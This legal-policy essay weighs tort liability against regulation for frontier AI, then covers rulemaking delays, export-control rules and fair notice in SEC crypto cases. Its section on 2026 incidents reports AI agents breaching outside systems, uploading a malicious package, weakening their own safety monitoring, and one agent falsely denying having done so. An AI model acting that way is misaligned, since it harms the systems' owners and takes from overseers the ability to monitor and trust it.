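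Administrative cost is the strongest reason to wait. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* observes that lawsuits may be cheaper for very unlikely events, since developing and enforcing regulations is slow and expensive. But the chapter also recommends regulation where companies are too poor to pay for the harm. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model may be both very unlikely and too expensive for the company to pay for. In the illustration, even a $10 million safety review would cost only 0.5% of the expected harm, so the company's inability to pay matters far more than the cost of the review. A larger drawback of regulation is that it delays useful models, which does not appear in any agency's budget.

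### Detection and delay in the 2026 incidents

Several incidents since the start of 2026 give some initial evidence about whether victims notice harm done by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

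A delay of a few months in reporting a breach hardly affects a claim for damages, since victims usually have years to sue, but it makes the damage much harder to limit. A government that does not know about a breach cannot fix the security gap, warn patients or ask whether the same agent has accessed other systems. Meanwhile, the developer may release another model with the same fault. Other incidents besides the Medicare breach were also reported late. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), and most of them dated from May or June.

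Anthropic's cases involved a failure of knowledge as much as of detection. Between 30 July and 9 September, the company disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

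Shavell's argument for liability depends on the company knowing the risk it is taking. Here Anthropic did not know that its own test was dangerous, so the prospect of paying damages could not have made it fix that error. It might still have made Anthropic check its test environments more carefully. A regulator would not have known either unless it had inspected the setup, and its officials would have needed considerable skill to find a mistake that Anthropic's engineers had missed.

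Agents may also make detection harder. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases of agents taking routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that the company thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. A developer that loses its monitoring may not know about the next incident, and then nobody can sue over it.

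All these cases became public, so we cannot tell from them how many others did not. They suggest that outsiders depend heavily on what developers choose to reveal and often learn of an incident well after it happened. Lawsuits alone therefore look inadequate on this condition. The least burdensome improvement is a legal duty to report incidents quickly. Several frontier AI laws now include such a duty, which also makes lawsuits easier to bring.

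### The case for relying on liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil accepts much of this but still wants liability at the centre of AI policy. He wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) in response to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see lawsuits mainly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. For Weil, the core problem is that companies take risks whose harms fall on other people, and liability makes the companies pay for those harms. It does not require officials to know in advance which precautions will work.

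Present law falls well short of that aim. In most cases a victim has to prove negligence, and courts allow punitive damages (awards above the victim's actual loss) only within tight limits. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's own summary of the argument, proposes changing both. By early 2026 the plan also included requiring developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with the dangerous abilities of their models, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

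Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts already apply this rule to uncommon activities that remain dangerous no matter how carefully people do them. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The comparison is reasonable because only a few companies train frontier models, even though using a chatbot is now an everyday activity. Strict liability also means that a judge has to measure the harm but does not have to decide the difficult technical question of what a reasonable AI company would have done.

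Strict liability does not ensure that a company can pay, however, and Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible. Weil proposes collecting some of the money earlier. When a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk that the developer took.

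Such an award would have to be large. Suppose the model in the earlier illustration also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $100 million of damage, and the same $0.5 billion precaution would prevent both. If the catastrophe happened, the company could not pay $180 billion of the $200 billion in harm, so the expected unpaid harm is $1.8 billion. Because the smaller accident has only a 10% chance of happening, the court would have to award ten times that amount, $18 billion, in punitive damages. The company's total expected liability would then be about $2 billion, the same as the expected harm to society, and it would buy the precaution.

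An award of $18 billion for $100 million of damage would face serious constitutional trouble. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, and this one would be 180 times. The Court had upheld a higher ratio in TXO v. Alliance Resources (1993), where a plurality considered the harm that the defendant's scheme could have done. But in Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court explained that such potential harm meant harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit. Congress could change much of tort law to help Weil's plan, but it cannot remove a constitutional limit.

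Weil's argument also depends on small accidents being much more common than catastrophes. If the chance of the smaller accident were 5%, the right award would be $36 billion, which the company could not pay either. The company would still expect to lose about $1.2 billion in all, so it would buy the $0.5 billion precaution but refuse one that cost $1.5 billion, even though the more expensive one would be worth the cost to society.

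A worse difficulty, which Weil concedes, is that liability could give companies strong incentives to prevent small accidents that serve as warning shots without doing much about catastrophic risk. Suppose a company could eliminate the 10% risk by spending $50 million to block embarrassing but minor failures. That would save it $1.8 billion in expected liability, and it would have no reason to pay for precautions against catastrophe. The proposed safeguard is to allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the risk of the larger one.

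That condition is sensible, but it removes some of liability's original advantage. A jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened and decide which engineering measures would have prevented it. The same questions made regulation look difficult, and a jury would have less expertise than a regulator and only a few weeks to answer them. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* reports that most objections come from people who doubt that AI poses catastrophic risks or that the plan could pass politically. The problem with warning shots and juries remains even for someone who shares Weil's view of the risk.

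The 2026 incidents are close to the cases Weil has in mind. The Medicare breach did little direct damage, so ordinary compensation would be small, and a punitive award could reflect the harm the agent might have done. But the award would depend on evidence held mostly by OpenAI. Anthropic's published judgement that its own models acted recklessly would help any plaintiff who sued the company. If statements like that led to multibillion-dollar awards, lawyers would advise companies to investigate less and publish nothing. A large penalty for near misses therefore needs to come with a duty to report them and a separate penalty for failing to do so.

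Insurance is the more promising part of the plan because it can influence a company before any harm occurs. Full cover for the model in the illustration would cost about $2 billion without the precaution and very little with it, so the company would save money by spending $0.5 billion on the precaution. This works only if the insurer can check what precautions the company has taken. Otherwise it has to charge companies the same premium however careful they are, and insurance makes them less careful.

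Insurers would also have to be able to pay. Tran notes that major insurers are already testing policies for losses caused by chatbot errors, where they can identify the victims and measure the harm. For the largest risks, such as nuclear accidents, governments often have to back private insurers. If they did the same for AI, the public would bear part of the risk, and the government would have a strong reason to inspect developers to protect its own money.

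An insurance requirement that grows with a model's dangerous abilities is also a form of regulation before harm. Somebody has to define those abilities, measure them before release and turn away uninsured developers. In practice, Weil's plan would need many of the same procedures as a licensing system, although insurers would make many of the decisions that officials make under a licence. The plan is therefore closer to the position of van der Merwe and colleagues than the words "centerpiece" and "gap-filler" suggest.

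*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that it is generally best to use both liability and regulation. Regulators make mistakes because they do not know enough about the risk, and liability is weak because companies may not be sued or may be unable to pay. When the two are combined, the regulator can set a lower safety standard than it would if it acted alone, because the threat of lawsuits gives companies that know of further dangers a reason to do more. For frontier AI developers, this suggests requiring a few basic precautions while still allowing a company that complied to be held liable if it ignored a risk it knew about.

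### Harm that nobody can repair

A court cannot compensate the dead, and Tran points out that the worst AI catastrophes would exceed any single state's capacity to remedy them, although experts disagree about how likely such events are. For these harms, a system that acts after the harm can help only by deterring companies beforehand. That deterrence is limited because a company has the same amount to lose from a disaster that bankrupts it as from one a thousand times worse.

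Irreversible harm is therefore the clearest reason to act first, but it can be used to justify too much precaution. The $0.5 billion precaution was worth taking against $200 billion of harm if the chance of that harm was above 0.25%. Against $20 trillion of harm, the threshold falls to one in 40,000. Nobody can tell whether a new model's chance of causing such a disaster is one in 40,000 or one in 400,000, and a sufficiently worried official could use the same arithmetic to demand almost anything. Stopping a model also does irreversible harm, for example to patients who needed a medicine it would have helped discover.

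A workable policy would require some evidence of danger, such as a test result or an earlier incident, and start with light, temporary precautions. Holding a model back for a month of testing is far less burdensome than banning it, and the government can reverse the decision if the tests find nothing. Justifying a permanent ban would require a much better estimate of the risk than anyone has today.

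Lesser harms should be treated differently from severe ones, even when the same model causes both. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) complain that the media use "AI legislation" for laws on deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue systems alike. They list the choice between preventing harm and responding to it as one of seven factors in designing a law. A false statement about one person usually has an identifiable victim and a defendant who can pay, so a lawsuit is often good enough. Bias in a hiring system is harder to address through lawsuits, because rejected applicants may never learn why they were rejected. A model that could help someone attack a power grid should be checked before release.

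For the most dangerous models, Shavell's conditions favour acting before harm, while Kaplow's suggest delaying precise rules because there are few models and they change quickly. A government can do both by requiring developers to satisfy an open standard before release, letting officials judge each model against it, and fixing precise tests only for dangers that have become familiar. The drawback is that officials would have a good deal of discretion in an industry where their decisions can determine whether a competitor succeeds or fails.

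### A lawsuit that comes before the harm

Lawsuits normally follow harm, but a court can also forbid an act before it happens. On 12 November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

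Such an order, called an injunction, aims to prevent the harm, so it avoids the problem of companies that cannot pay. In effect, private plaintiffs are asking a judge to regulate. Citing the leaders' warnings is a clever way for the nonprofits to address the problem of knowledge, because the leaders have the best information. The companies can reply that a general warning about the technology does not prove that any particular model is dangerous, and that a business does not act unfairly by being candid about risk.

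The plaintiffs also have to show that they are entitled to sue. California's main statute on unfair competition generally requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, and it is hard to see how a catastrophe that has not occurred could have caused such a loss. The nonprofits may be able to show present losses, such as money they have had to spend responding to the companies' conduct, but those losses have little to do with human extinction.

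If they overcame that obstacle, the judge would face work that courts are poorly suited to do. Courts lack technical expertise and depend on the parties for evidence, as Yoo explains, and agencies are better at remedies that need day-to-day supervision. A judge who halted "the most advanced" models would have to define which models those were, update the definition as the technology changed and decide when it was safe to resume. The order would bind only the companies in the case, so Microsoft, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI could continue.

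A narrower order would suit a court much better. A judge could require a company to run a specific test before its next release, or to tell victims promptly when one of its agents enters their systems, and later decide whether the company had complied. The nonprofits are more likely to get such terms in a settlement than to win the halt they requested.

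## Does rulemaking take too long for AI?

A general rule can prevent harm only if the agency finishes it in time. Researchers who have timed large numbers of rules mostly doubt critics' claim that rulemaking has ossified, but few of those rules resemble a contested rule on a new technology.

### Where the time goes

The public part of rulemaking is fairly short. Agencies usually take comments for 30 to 60 days, and the Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum. Most of the work happens earlier. Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, cites a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules by Wendy Wagner and two colleagues. The EPA spent an average of about four years preparing a proposal and another year and a half turning it into a final rule. It often kept changing the rule for years afterwards in response to lawsuits and requests to reconsider.

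The table shows the steps for a major rule, roughly one that will affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. A duty to test frontier models before release could easily qualify, since a few weeks' delay to a product that earns billions of dollars would cost that much.

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The agency gathers evidence, estimates costs and benefits, and drafts a proposal | About 4 years in the EPA study, including the first White House review |
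| First White House review | The president's budget office examines the draft | Normally up to 90 days |
| Comment period | Anyone may send criticism and evidence | Usually 30 to 60 days |
| Final drafting | The agency answers the comments, revises the rule and sends it to the White House again | Most of the 1.5 years after the proposal in the EPA study |
| Waiting period | Companies prepare, and Congress may reject the rule | At least 60 days |
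| Court review | Opponents ask a court to strike the rule down | Often a year or more |

Preparation takes so long largely because of the courts. Judges may strike down a final rule if the proposal did not foreshadow it, or if the agency failed to disclose a study it relied on. Wagner and colleagues concluded that a rule "must be essentially in final form at the proposed rule stage" to survive in court. This is awkward for AI because the agency would have to settle most of the content before it received formal comments, and those comments might be its best chance to hear from people who had worked with the newest models.

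### The ossification debate

Thomas McGarity gave the standard account of why rulemaking is slow, a problem known as ossification, in a 1992 article, *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*. He argued that since about the late 1970s, courts, presidents and Congress had all added demands to a procedure that Congress meant to be simple. Courts take a "hard look" at an agency's reasoning, so officials who fear losing in court prepare an answer to every objection an opponent might raise, which takes years of staff time. The agency then attempts fewer rules and turns to guidance or individual cases. If McGarity is right, ossification explains part of the preference for enforcement that Brummer and colleagues describe.

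Jason Webb Yackee, a law professor, and Susan Webb Yackee, a political scientist, have done the most to test whether rulemaking is slow. Their 2010 study covered 14,495 rules that federal agencies began between 1988 and 2006. Cary Coglianese, reviewing the study in The Regulatory Review (*In Search of Slowness*), reports that agencies finished most of these rules well within two years. Rules that went through White House review were finished sooner than others, even after the Yackees accounted for deadlines and agency budgets. But among the small group of rules that had already taken unusually long, White House review was associated with further delay.

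The Yackees suspect that agencies give more attention to rules the White House will review. That may be right, but a correlation between White House review and faster rulemaking does not show that more review would speed up rulemaking. A rule on frontier AI could also be one of the exceptionally slow ones, because the companies can afford to fight it and experts disagree about the risk.

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined the 2,718 rules that the Department of the Interior, which manages federal land and wildlife, issued through notice and comment from 1950 to 1990. If rulemaking had ossified in the mid-1970s, rules should have taken much longer after 1975 than before, but the difference was small. Interior finished most of them within a year of proposing them and the vast majority within two. The Yackees called the evidence that ossification was a serious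 or widespread problem "mixed and relatively weak".

Pierce replied that the Yackees had tested the wrong rules, because ossification affects only the hundred or so rules a year with high economic stakes, and agencies can deal with routine matters quickly. The Yackees had also measured from the proposal, which leaves out the years of preparation before it. Pierce scaled up their two-year figure using the EPA's ratio of preparation to completion and estimated a total of six to eight years.

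That estimate is shaky because the EPA study was about limits on toxic air pollution, and Interior may need far less time to prepare a rule on, say, fishing in a wildlife refuge. For AI, though, the pollution limits are probably the better comparison, because they are technical and contested, and the agency depends on information that the companies hold.

Pierce also disputes the use of 1975 as the dividing line. He argues that courts had already made rulemaking slow by the early 1970s, and that Supreme Court decisions in 1973 and 1978 made it easier by stopping lower courts from demanding trial-type hearings. Comparing the periods before and after 1975 might therefore show little change even if rulemaking was slow throughout. This is a fair criticism of the test, but the Yackees were testing the thesis as stated by McGarity, its best-known advocate, who had dated the problem to the second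 half of the 1970s.

It is also hard to decide how slow is too slow. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a shorter version of the reply, Pierce (2014) suggests judging agencies by the deadlines Congress sets, which they rarely meet. He also compares the modern road safety agency, which took twenty years to issue a rule on one well-known hazard, with a federal board in the 1850s that took five years to do what was needed to reduce steamboat explosions. No court could review the board's actions at the time. The missed deadlines are better evidence than this comparison, since anyone can find one quick regulator and one slow one. However, agencies may miss them partly because Congress is too optimistic when it sets them.

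The most recent study covers the states, which matter for AI because the frontier AI laws passed so far in the US are state laws. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 agency leaders from all 50 states. The answers suggest that state agencies issue many rules and do so quickly, and the Yackees conclude that fears about procedure may be exaggerated. But the survey relies on officials' accounts of their own agencies, and few of those officials have probably written a rule on anything like a frontier model.

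These studies make it hard to believe that notice and comment is slow in general, but they don't settle whether it is slow for rules that rich companies oppose and that rest on uncertain science. Pierce conceded in 2012 that nobody had systematically measured the total time and effort such rules take. The datasets also can't include rules that officials considered but never proposed, so they offer little evidence on the last step in McGarity's argument, the step most relevant to choosing between rules and cases.

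### The FTC's slower procedure

The FTC is a useful test of how procedure affects rulemaking because Congress made its process more demanding. When the FTC writes rules against unfair or deceptive practices, it must follow the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 and later amendments. It has to publish an advance notice before the proposal, show that the practice is prevalent, and offer a hearing at which parties can sometimes cross-examine witnesses. If the rule would affect the economy by more than $100 million a year, the FTC must also publish a preliminary analysis of the rule's costs, benefits and alternatives.

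Jeffrey Lubbers, an administrative law scholar, calculated in 2015 that the FTC had taken about five and a half years on average to issue rules under this procedure, compared with about three years under ordinary notice and comment. The gap fits the ossification thesis. Both sets of rules came from the same agency, but they also differed in subject and political support, which may explain some of the gap.

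The "click-to-cancel" rule shows the risk of the FTC trying to save time. The rule, which the Eighth Circuit later vacated, would have made companies let customers leave a subscription as easily as they had joined. The FTC published its first notice in October 2019 and finished the rule five years later. It did not prepare a preliminary analysis because it estimated that the rule would cost less than $100 million a year. The judge who presided over the FTC's hearing found that the cost would be higher, according to Mayer Brown's *Click-to-Cancelled! Eighth Circuit Vacates Federal Trade Commission’s Revised Negative Option Rule* (2025), but the agency went ahead without doing the analysis.

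On 8 July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's entire click-to-cancel rule, six days before a compliance deadline that the FTC had already postponed, according to Keller and Heckman's *Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals Strikes Down FTC's Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2025). Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC's Negative Option Rule for Procedural Violations* (2025) explains that the court objected because the public had lost the chance to comment on alternatives and on the FTC's figures. Both Republican commissioners had voted against the rule, but Covington's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule* (2025) points out that the commission kept defending it in full after Republicans took control, so the change of government does not explain the loss.

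This indirectly supports McGarity's thesis. The FTC prepared too little, which saved perhaps a few months but lost five years of work. Lawyers at other agencies will presumably conclude that they should leave nothing out, which is how McGarity thought rulemaking became slow.

In March 2026, eight months after the ruling, the FTC started the rulemaking over. It issued a notice that contained no draft rule and asked whether a new rule was needed, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026). If the second attempt takes as long as the first, the FTC will finish the rule in 2031.

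Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026) notes that the FTC has meanwhile kept suing companies under an existing statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle one of these cases, over its Prime membership. That is an impressive result, but it came 27 months after the FTC filed the case, and the settlement did not bind other sellers.

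If the FTC wanted to require cyber testing of frontier models as a matter of consumer protection, it would have to use the Magnuson-Moss procedure unless Congress gave it an easier one. A defeat in court would also waste more work than it did for the subscription rule. Online subscriptions have changed little since 2019, so the FTC can reuse much of its research, but an agency that lost an AI testing rule in court after five years would have to redo most of the technical work.

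### White House review since 2025

In February 2025, an executive order required independent commissions such as the FTC to send their draft rules to the president's budget office for review, which they had not previously had to do. The FTC announced on 30 January 2026 that it had submitted its new subscription notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Clicking All the Right Boxes* (2026), and it released the notice 40 days later. So the review need not add much time, at least when the agency is only asking questions.

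The larger effect is on which rules an agency can start. Another order, from January 2025, requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, though it exempts national security rules. An AI rule presented as consumer protection would therefore face an obstacle that an export control would avoid. The Yackees' reassuring results on White House review predate both orders.

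### Shortcuts and their risks

Agencies skip the usual steps more often than the ossification debate might suggest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that they issued about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposal.

The mildest shortcut is a direct final rule. The agency publishes a rule that will take effect on a stated date unless someone submits a serious objection. If someone does, the agency withdraws the rule and begins ordinary notice and comment. This works for corrections and other uncontroversial changes, but a rule on frontier models would probably draw a serious objection quickly.

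An agency can instead claim good cause and issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before anyone comments. Courts read the good cause exception narrowly, and a judge who rejects the agency's reasons can strike down the rule after companies have started to comply. But the exception covers real emergencies. In Biden v. Missouri (2022), the Supreme Court let the government require vaccination of health care workers during the pandemic without taking comments first, even though officials had spent two months preparing the rule.

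An AI regulator could make a similar argument soon after a serious incident, such as the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. It would struggle to do so a year later, because a court would ask why it hadn't used that year to take comments. The shortcut therefore suits an agency that has prepared a rule in advance and is waiting for an emergency to issue it.

Comments also matter less once a rule is in force, because companies have spent money on complying and officials have committed to the rule. In Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania (2020), the Supreme Court held that an agency could take comments on an interim rule and then validly make it final, and refused to examine whether officials had kept an open mind. The decision makes interim rules legally safer for agencies but gives commenters less reason to expect officials to listen.

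### The November 2026 rule on AI chips

The Commerce Department has gone furthest in making AI policy through quick rules. Its Bureau of Industry and Security runs US export controls, and the export-control statute exempts it from ordinary notice and comment. On 16 November 2026 the bureau released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they may not import. The rule took effect three days later. Comments remain open until 19 January 2027, two months after companies had to start complying.

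The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already did so have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed that also accounts for the precision of its calculations. The bureau applies the threshold to the combined power of linked data centres.

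This was a large change to make in three days. Since 2009 the bureau had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Lawyers at Morrison Foerster consider some of the rule's claims about whether past arrangements were legal contestable, and they advise companies to comment on the threshold and on how the bureau adds up linked sites. Under ordinary procedure, the bureau would have heard those objections before anyone had to obey the rule.

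The decision to make the rule took much longer than three days. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, also as an interim final rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the bureau announced that it would not enforce that rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The new rule, which formally repealed the old one, came eighteen months later. The EPA, which had no exemption, took about as long on average to turn a proposal into a final rule.

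Notice and comment cannot explain that delay, because the bureau did not have to use it. The government may have had trouble deciding what it wanted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, so at least three parts of the executive branch were involved. An AI regulator that was also exempt from notice and comment could still spend a year and a half waiting for other officials to agree.

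Meanwhile companies had to work out which parts of the old system still applied. Confusion persisted for more than a year after the bureau's announcement, so on 31 May 2026 it issued guidance confirming that one licence requirement from 2023 was still in force. The guidance covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

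Rules that an agency can make quickly are also easy to undo. On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published another interim rule, which extended export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. About six weeks later it suspended the rule for a year, and it has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A developer that had spent heavily on complying in the first month would have done better to wait. If companies come to expect reversals like this, they will be slower to obey the next rule, and the agency will lose some of the speed it gained by skipping public comment.

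### What eighteen months of progress does to a rule

While the Commerce Department was replacing its chip rule, AI systems went from failing a well-known reasoning test to nearly mastering it. The test, ARC-AGI-2, is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a pattern from a few examples. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

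Suppose an agency had proposed a rule in May 2025 that imposed extra duties on any model scoring above 50% on this test. No model would have been covered at the time. At the EPA's average pace, the rule would have become final in November 2026, and by then the test could no longer have distinguished the best model from a slightly better one. If the agency had also taken the EPA's four years to prepare the proposal, it would have started in May 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

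The example is deliberately unfavourable to rulemaking. A puzzle score is a poor measure of danger, and a sensible agency would not base a rule on it. Researchers also tend to design benchmarks around tasks that current models do badly, so scores can rise faster than models become useful or dangerous. But a cyber benchmark could go out of date in the same way, and an agency that wrote one into a regulation would have to amend the regulation to replace it.

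An agency that sets a numerical threshold has to decide what the threshold is for before it can tell when it is out of date. The chip rule's limit of 12 million units equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022, or about 330 of its newer B200 chips. The limit adjusts automatically for faster chips because it measures computing power instead of the number of chips, but it does not adjust for better training methods, which let developers reach a given ability with less computing power. A limit meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach would therefore have to fall over time. If the aim were to regulate only the most advanced models, the limit would probably have to rise, because developers keep using more computing power to train them.

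Commerce's experience with chip export limits suggests that such numbers need revising about once a year. It limited chip exports to China in October 2022 and had to revise the limits a year later to close loopholes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) cited press reports that further updates would follow at least annually. An agency that needed five years for each revision could not keep to that schedule.

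Other parts of a rule would last much longer. Breaking into hospital computers will still be dangerous in 2031, so a duty to test for that ability should outlast any one test. Duties to report serious incidents, keep records of safety tests and let inspectors see those records should also last. These duties govern what a developer does after learning something about its model, and they need little revision when the model improves.

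The history of subscription rules supports this distinction, but it also shows that a rule's scope can become outdated. After the court struck down the click-to-cancel rule, the FTC's original 1973 rule came back into force. Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026* (2026) describes the rule as covering plans in which a seller announces each item, then ships it and bills the customer unless the customer refuses. Its requirement that sellers explain the terms is still reasonable after more than fifty years. But few people now subscribe to a book club by post, and the rule does not cover the online subscriptions they complain about. The 2010 statute requires online sellers to offer a "simple" way to stop charges, and that wording was broad enough to use against Amazon Prime.

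A long-lasting duty can fail if the agency defines too narrowly who must obey it. A reporting rule that covered only chatbots would have missed the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026. An agency writing a rule for frontier AI would do better to define its scope broadly and either leave the choice of tests to guidance or individual decisions, or write into the rule a faster way to revise them.

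This would also make the rule easier to defend in court, since the agency would have fewer technical choices to justify. A duty to report incidents would still be useful if it took effect in 2031, but until then governments would rely on what developers chose to tell them. A legislature that wants such a duty sooner can write it into the statute and leave only the details to the agency.

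## Do companies get fair warning when policy is made through cases?

An agency that finds rulemaking too slow can often make the same policy by deciding cases. The first company it pursues may learn what the law requires only when the agency accuses it of a breach. The doctrine of fair notice limits how harshly the government can treat that company. The longest recent argument about those limits concerned the SEC's application of a 1946 Supreme Court decision about orange groves to crypto assets.

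### When a court will cancel a penalty

The leading agency case began at a General Electric workshop in Georgia that dismantled old electrical transformers containing PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. The company rinsed the transformers with solvent, distilled the dirty solvent, reused the clean part and burned the rest. The EPA thought its regulations required burning all the solvent without distilling it first, and fined General Electric $25,000.

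In *General Electric Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1995), the D.C. Circuit accepted the EPA's reading of its regulations as permissible but cancelled the fine. The court asked whether a company acting in good faith could have worked out the EPA's standards with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's other public statements. General Electric could not have, because its own reading was also reasonable and the EPA's offices had disagreed about what the regulations meant.

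The Supreme Court took a similar approach in FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2012). It set aside the FCC's orders penalising broadcasts for brief swearing and nudity because the agency had adopted its stricter policy after they aired. Neither decision stopped the agency from enforcing its policy against later conduct. Fair notice therefore mostly protects the first company an agency pursues, because everyone else can read about the case. It does little for a company that the agency has warned directly, since a clear letter gives notice even if the regulation is obscure.

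Companies are also entitled to less warning when an agency asks a court to apply a statute than when it enforces its own regulation, as an appeals court held in FTC v. Wyndham (2015), a data-security case. This made it harder for crypto companies to argue that they lacked fair notice, because the SEC's claims depended on the meaning of "security" in statutes from the 1930s. An AI developer would have the same difficulty if the FTC sued it for an unfair practice.

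### From orange groves to tokens

Most of a crypto company's obligations depend on whether the asset it issues or trades is a security. An issuer has to register a securities offering with the SEC and publish detailed information about its business, unless an exemption applies. A platform that trades securities has to register as an exchange. Congress put "investment contract" on its list of securities but never defined the term.

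The Supreme Court defined "investment contract" in SEC v. W.J. Howey Co. (1946). A Florida company had sold strips of orange grove together with contracts to tend the trees and sell the fruit. Most buyers lived far away and did not plan to farm. The Court held that the buyers had bought investment contracts because they had put money into a common enterprise and expected profits from other people's efforts. In Kaplow's terms, the Howey test is an open standard. The Court wanted a flexible principle so that promoters could not escape the law by inventing a product the law did not list.

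In July 2017 the SEC applied the Howey test to The DAO, an organisation that ran on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Investors paid in ether, Ethereum's own currency, and received tokens that let them vote on projects and share the earnings. The tokens easily met the test. The SEC published its reasoning in a report and charged nobody, which is about as fair as announcing a policy through a case can be. But it said only that securities law might apply to other tokens, depending on the facts and circumstances.

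Many later tokens were much harder to classify. Filecoin lets its holder rent storage space on other people's hard drives, so some buyers want the storage and others hope the price will rise. Ether no longer has a central promoter whose efforts could produce the profit. Even the elements of the test were in some doubt, because an SEC opinion from 2004 could be read to mean that a common enterprise was not required. The SEC corrected that impression only in March 2026, in a footnote to *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), a joint release with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

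### The enforcement campaign

The SEC used the test sparingly at first. In a separate opinion in the Third Circuit's *Coinbase Inc v. SEC* (2025), Judge Stephanos Bibas recounts that the agency pursued serious frauds, tokens that resembled shares, and a few tokens that gave access to a service. Meanwhile, thousands of token sales went ahead without trouble, and the market grew to $3 trillion.

Crypto prices fell sharply in 2022. That September, Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said the vast majority of nearly 10,000 tokens were securities. Two months later, the exchange FTX collapsed and turned out to be a fraud. In June 2023, the SEC sued two of the largest surviving exchanges, Binance and Coinbase, one day apart. It accused Coinbase of operating as an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency.

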